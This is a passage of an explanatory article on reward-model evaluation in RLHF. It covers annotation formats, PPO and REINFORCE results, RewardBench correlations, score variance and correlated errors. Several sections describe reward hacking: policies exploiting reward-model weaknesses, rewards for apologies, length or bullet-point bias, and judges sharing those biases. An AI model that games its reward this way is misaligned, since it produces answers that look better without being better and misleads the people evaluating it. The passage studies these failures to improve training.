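| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The REINFORCE model had the highest Arena-Hard score of any model at the time, ahead of GPT-4o (79.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.2). The PPO model's gain of 2.9 points could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval overlaps the starting model's.

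Both reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, so the annotations do not explain the 26-point difference between them on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO did worse because of errors in its critic. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many answers at each training step. Changing the algorithm made far more difference than one would expect from changing the reward model, since the two-stage and ratings-only models were only 0.7 points apart on RewardBench.

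The REINFORCE model's answers were also 27% longer. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 19.5 points even after correction for length, so the extra length probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The additional text was sometimes useful. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the model spelled out the word and counted correctly, while every other model in the comparison answered two. The large gains were on tests where a version of GPT-4 judged the answers. Scores on standard tests changed little, going from 82.2 to 82.4 on general knowledge (MMLU), from 91.6 to 90.9 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and from 80.5 to 83.5 on programming (HumanEval).

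### The missing control

Wang and colleagues compared two PPO runs, one with the two-stage reward model and one with an older reward model trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings. The resulting policies scored 58.6 and 49.3 on Arena-Hard, and 43.8 and 38.2 on AlpacaEval, respectively. To measure the effect of combining formats, they could have used the ratings-only model that scored 93.0 in place of the older one.

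The reward models differed in more than their annotations. The older one started from Llama 3 and the newer one from Llama 3.1, which Wang and colleagues had found to be a better starting point. The older one predicted five attributes, while the ratings stage of the newer one used only helpfulness. The newer one's weights were also extrapolated. It scored 5.3 points higher than the older one on RewardBench (94.1 against 88.8), but less than a point higher than a ratings-only model with the same starting point.

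The policy trained with the newer reward model also had more training, with two rounds of PPO instead of one, because a second round didn't help with the older reward model. That may itself be a sign that the newer reward model is better, but it means that the final scores also reflect the extra training. The same policy's answers were 22% longer, which could have raised its Arena-Hard score.

The newer reward model may also have benefited from sharing its starting model with the policy. Malik and colleagues found that training works much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different lines of models. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related, so the effect may be small here, but the experiment can't rule it out.

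### Whether better benchmark scores produce better policies

Even a well-controlled gain on RewardBench might not carry over to the policy. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different reward models. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, each reward model chose which answers to prefer, and the researchers trained on those choices with DPO. People then compared the resulting chat models on Chatbot Arena, casting 12,190 votes. Higher Arena scores mean more wins:

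| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 1172 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so three of these four reward models, including NVIDIA's earlier model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings, produced no detectable improvement. Another reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the score to 1216, so the method could work. The accompanying paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower quality in the models trained with them.

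Reward models' accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.80, when the researchers focused on each model's worst categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. If so, a second annotation format would help most in the areas where the reward model does badly, and an average over all categories could hide that benefit.

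RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results better than they predict reinforcement learning results. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones, provided that the reward model matched the policy's line of models and its training prompts. When either didn't match, the policies were clearly worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models.

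A reward model that does well on a benchmark can also do poorly at best-of-n selection. Jian and colleagues' smaller Bradley-Terry model beat PaTaRM on RewardBench, but when it picked the best of eight answers from Qwen3-4B, its picks won only 14.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, barely more than the 14.2% for answers picked at random.

### Accuracy and the spread of scores

One reason for these mismatches is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long.

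They tested this with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM to stand in for human judgement. One reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but its scores were closer together, and it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass over the training prompts, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the model with closely spaced scores. With longer training, accuracy mattered more, because policies trained with the less accurate models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

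This suggests that preferences could help in a way RewardBench would not detect. As a policy improves, more of its answers deserve a 3 or a 4, and a ratings model will score them close together. Training on preferences can spread those scores out. The effect should be largest with REINFORCE, because GRPO already enlarges small gaps by dividing by the spread of the scores. Wang and colleagues did not compare how widely their ratings-only and two-stage models spread the scores of one policy's answers, so this is still a guess, though it would be easy to check.

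Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some reward errors can speed up training. In a simplified model of policy training, the push on an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 60%, and the remaining answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.37, so the push is 0.006 for the best answer and 0.138 for the mediocre one, about 22 times as much. The policy can therefore settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, its push would become slightly negative and the best answer's would rise to 0.010.

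More precise ratings therefore don't always make training faster. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it is expected to harm a particular policy. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but their correlation with it was sometimes weak.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model's errors matter more during reinforcement learning than on a fixed test because training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. The reward and the true quality usually rise together at first, but later the reward can keep rising while the quality falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

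Human votes are too slow to track over-optimisation during training. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a large reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled the training data for smaller reward models and measured the true quality of the policies trained with them. Over-optimisation persisted, but larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

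Two reward models with almost the same accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

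The researchers also examined the reasons the reward models gave for their choices. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and a reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic answer, but only because that answer has a bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro judged that RRM-32B's reasons were wrong in 59.0% of the cases where its choice was right, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. This fits the collapse, since a policy can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. But the comparison doesn't prove that the wrong reasons caused the collapse, because the two reward models differ in size and training, and Gemini both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them.

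Ratings and preferences both record a verdict without the reasons for it. Training on verdicts alone can make a model's own reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct choices, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

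### Errors that a second format can reduce

How much a second format helps depends on whether the two formats make the same mistakes. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors of a reward model trained on one format. Another reward model, trained on the other format, has errors of the same size, and the developer averages the two scores. If all of these follow normal distributions and the errors are unrelated to quality, picking the best of 16 answers gives the following results:

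| Correlation between the two formats' errors | True quality of the chosen answer, above average | Share of the apparent gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| One format only | 1.25 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.44 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 53% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 50% |

If the two formats' errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding the second format provides only about a sixth of the benefit it would provide if the errors were independent. The calculation also understates over-optimisation, because quality in this model never falls, however many answers the developer samples. A policy in training can find unusual answers for which the reward model's errors are much larger.

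Some errors do differ between formats, so each format can correct the other. A strict annotator gives every answer a lower rating but can still compare two answers fairly. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, an assertive or flattering style swayed model judges far less when they scored answers separately than when they compared them. Random errors can also cancel out if annotators make them independently.

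An annotator who overlooks a false statement will probably rate the answer too highly and prefer it too. This is more likely in HelpSteer2 because the same person gave both judgements within minutes. Asking different people for the rating and the preference would make their errors more independent, but it wouldn't help with false statements that most people miss. Catching those takes annotators with more expertise, more time or better tools for checking facts.

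Both formats can also reward the same surface feature, such as length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models learn this preference. In LMArena's tests, a baseline that simply favours longer answers agreed with people on 59.8% of difficult prompts, more often than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.3%) or Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (56.6%). On questions with verifiable answers, the same baseline did worse than guessing. If annotators give long answers higher ratings and also prefer them in comparisons, combining the two formats will strengthen the bias.

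The evaluation may not reveal such a bias if the judge shares it. GPT-4 supplied some of RewardBench's labels, and versions of GPT-4 also judge AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. If the reward model and the judge both favor long, neatly formatted answers, the policy can score higher with both without producing better content. NVIDIA's two-stage reward model scored below chance on the RM-Bench pairs where the worse answer had the more appealing style, which makes it harder to tell how much of the rise to 85.0 on Arena-Hard reflects better content.

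Finally, judging the same answers a second time provides little information about answers unlike them. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on preferences between answers taken from UltraFeedback, from the policy itself, or from a mixture of the two. Models trained only on UltraFeedback's answers were 76.2% accurate on UltraFeedback but 58.7% accurate on the policy's own answers. Models trained only on the policy's answers were 63.0% accurate on UltraFeedback and 66.0% accurate on the policy's answers. The annotation format was the same throughout, so the choice of answers alone changed accuracy on the policy's answers by more than 7 points. As the policy changes during training, its answers become less like the ones people annotated. Collecting judgements of its new answers addresses that problem in a way that annotating the old ones in a second format can't.
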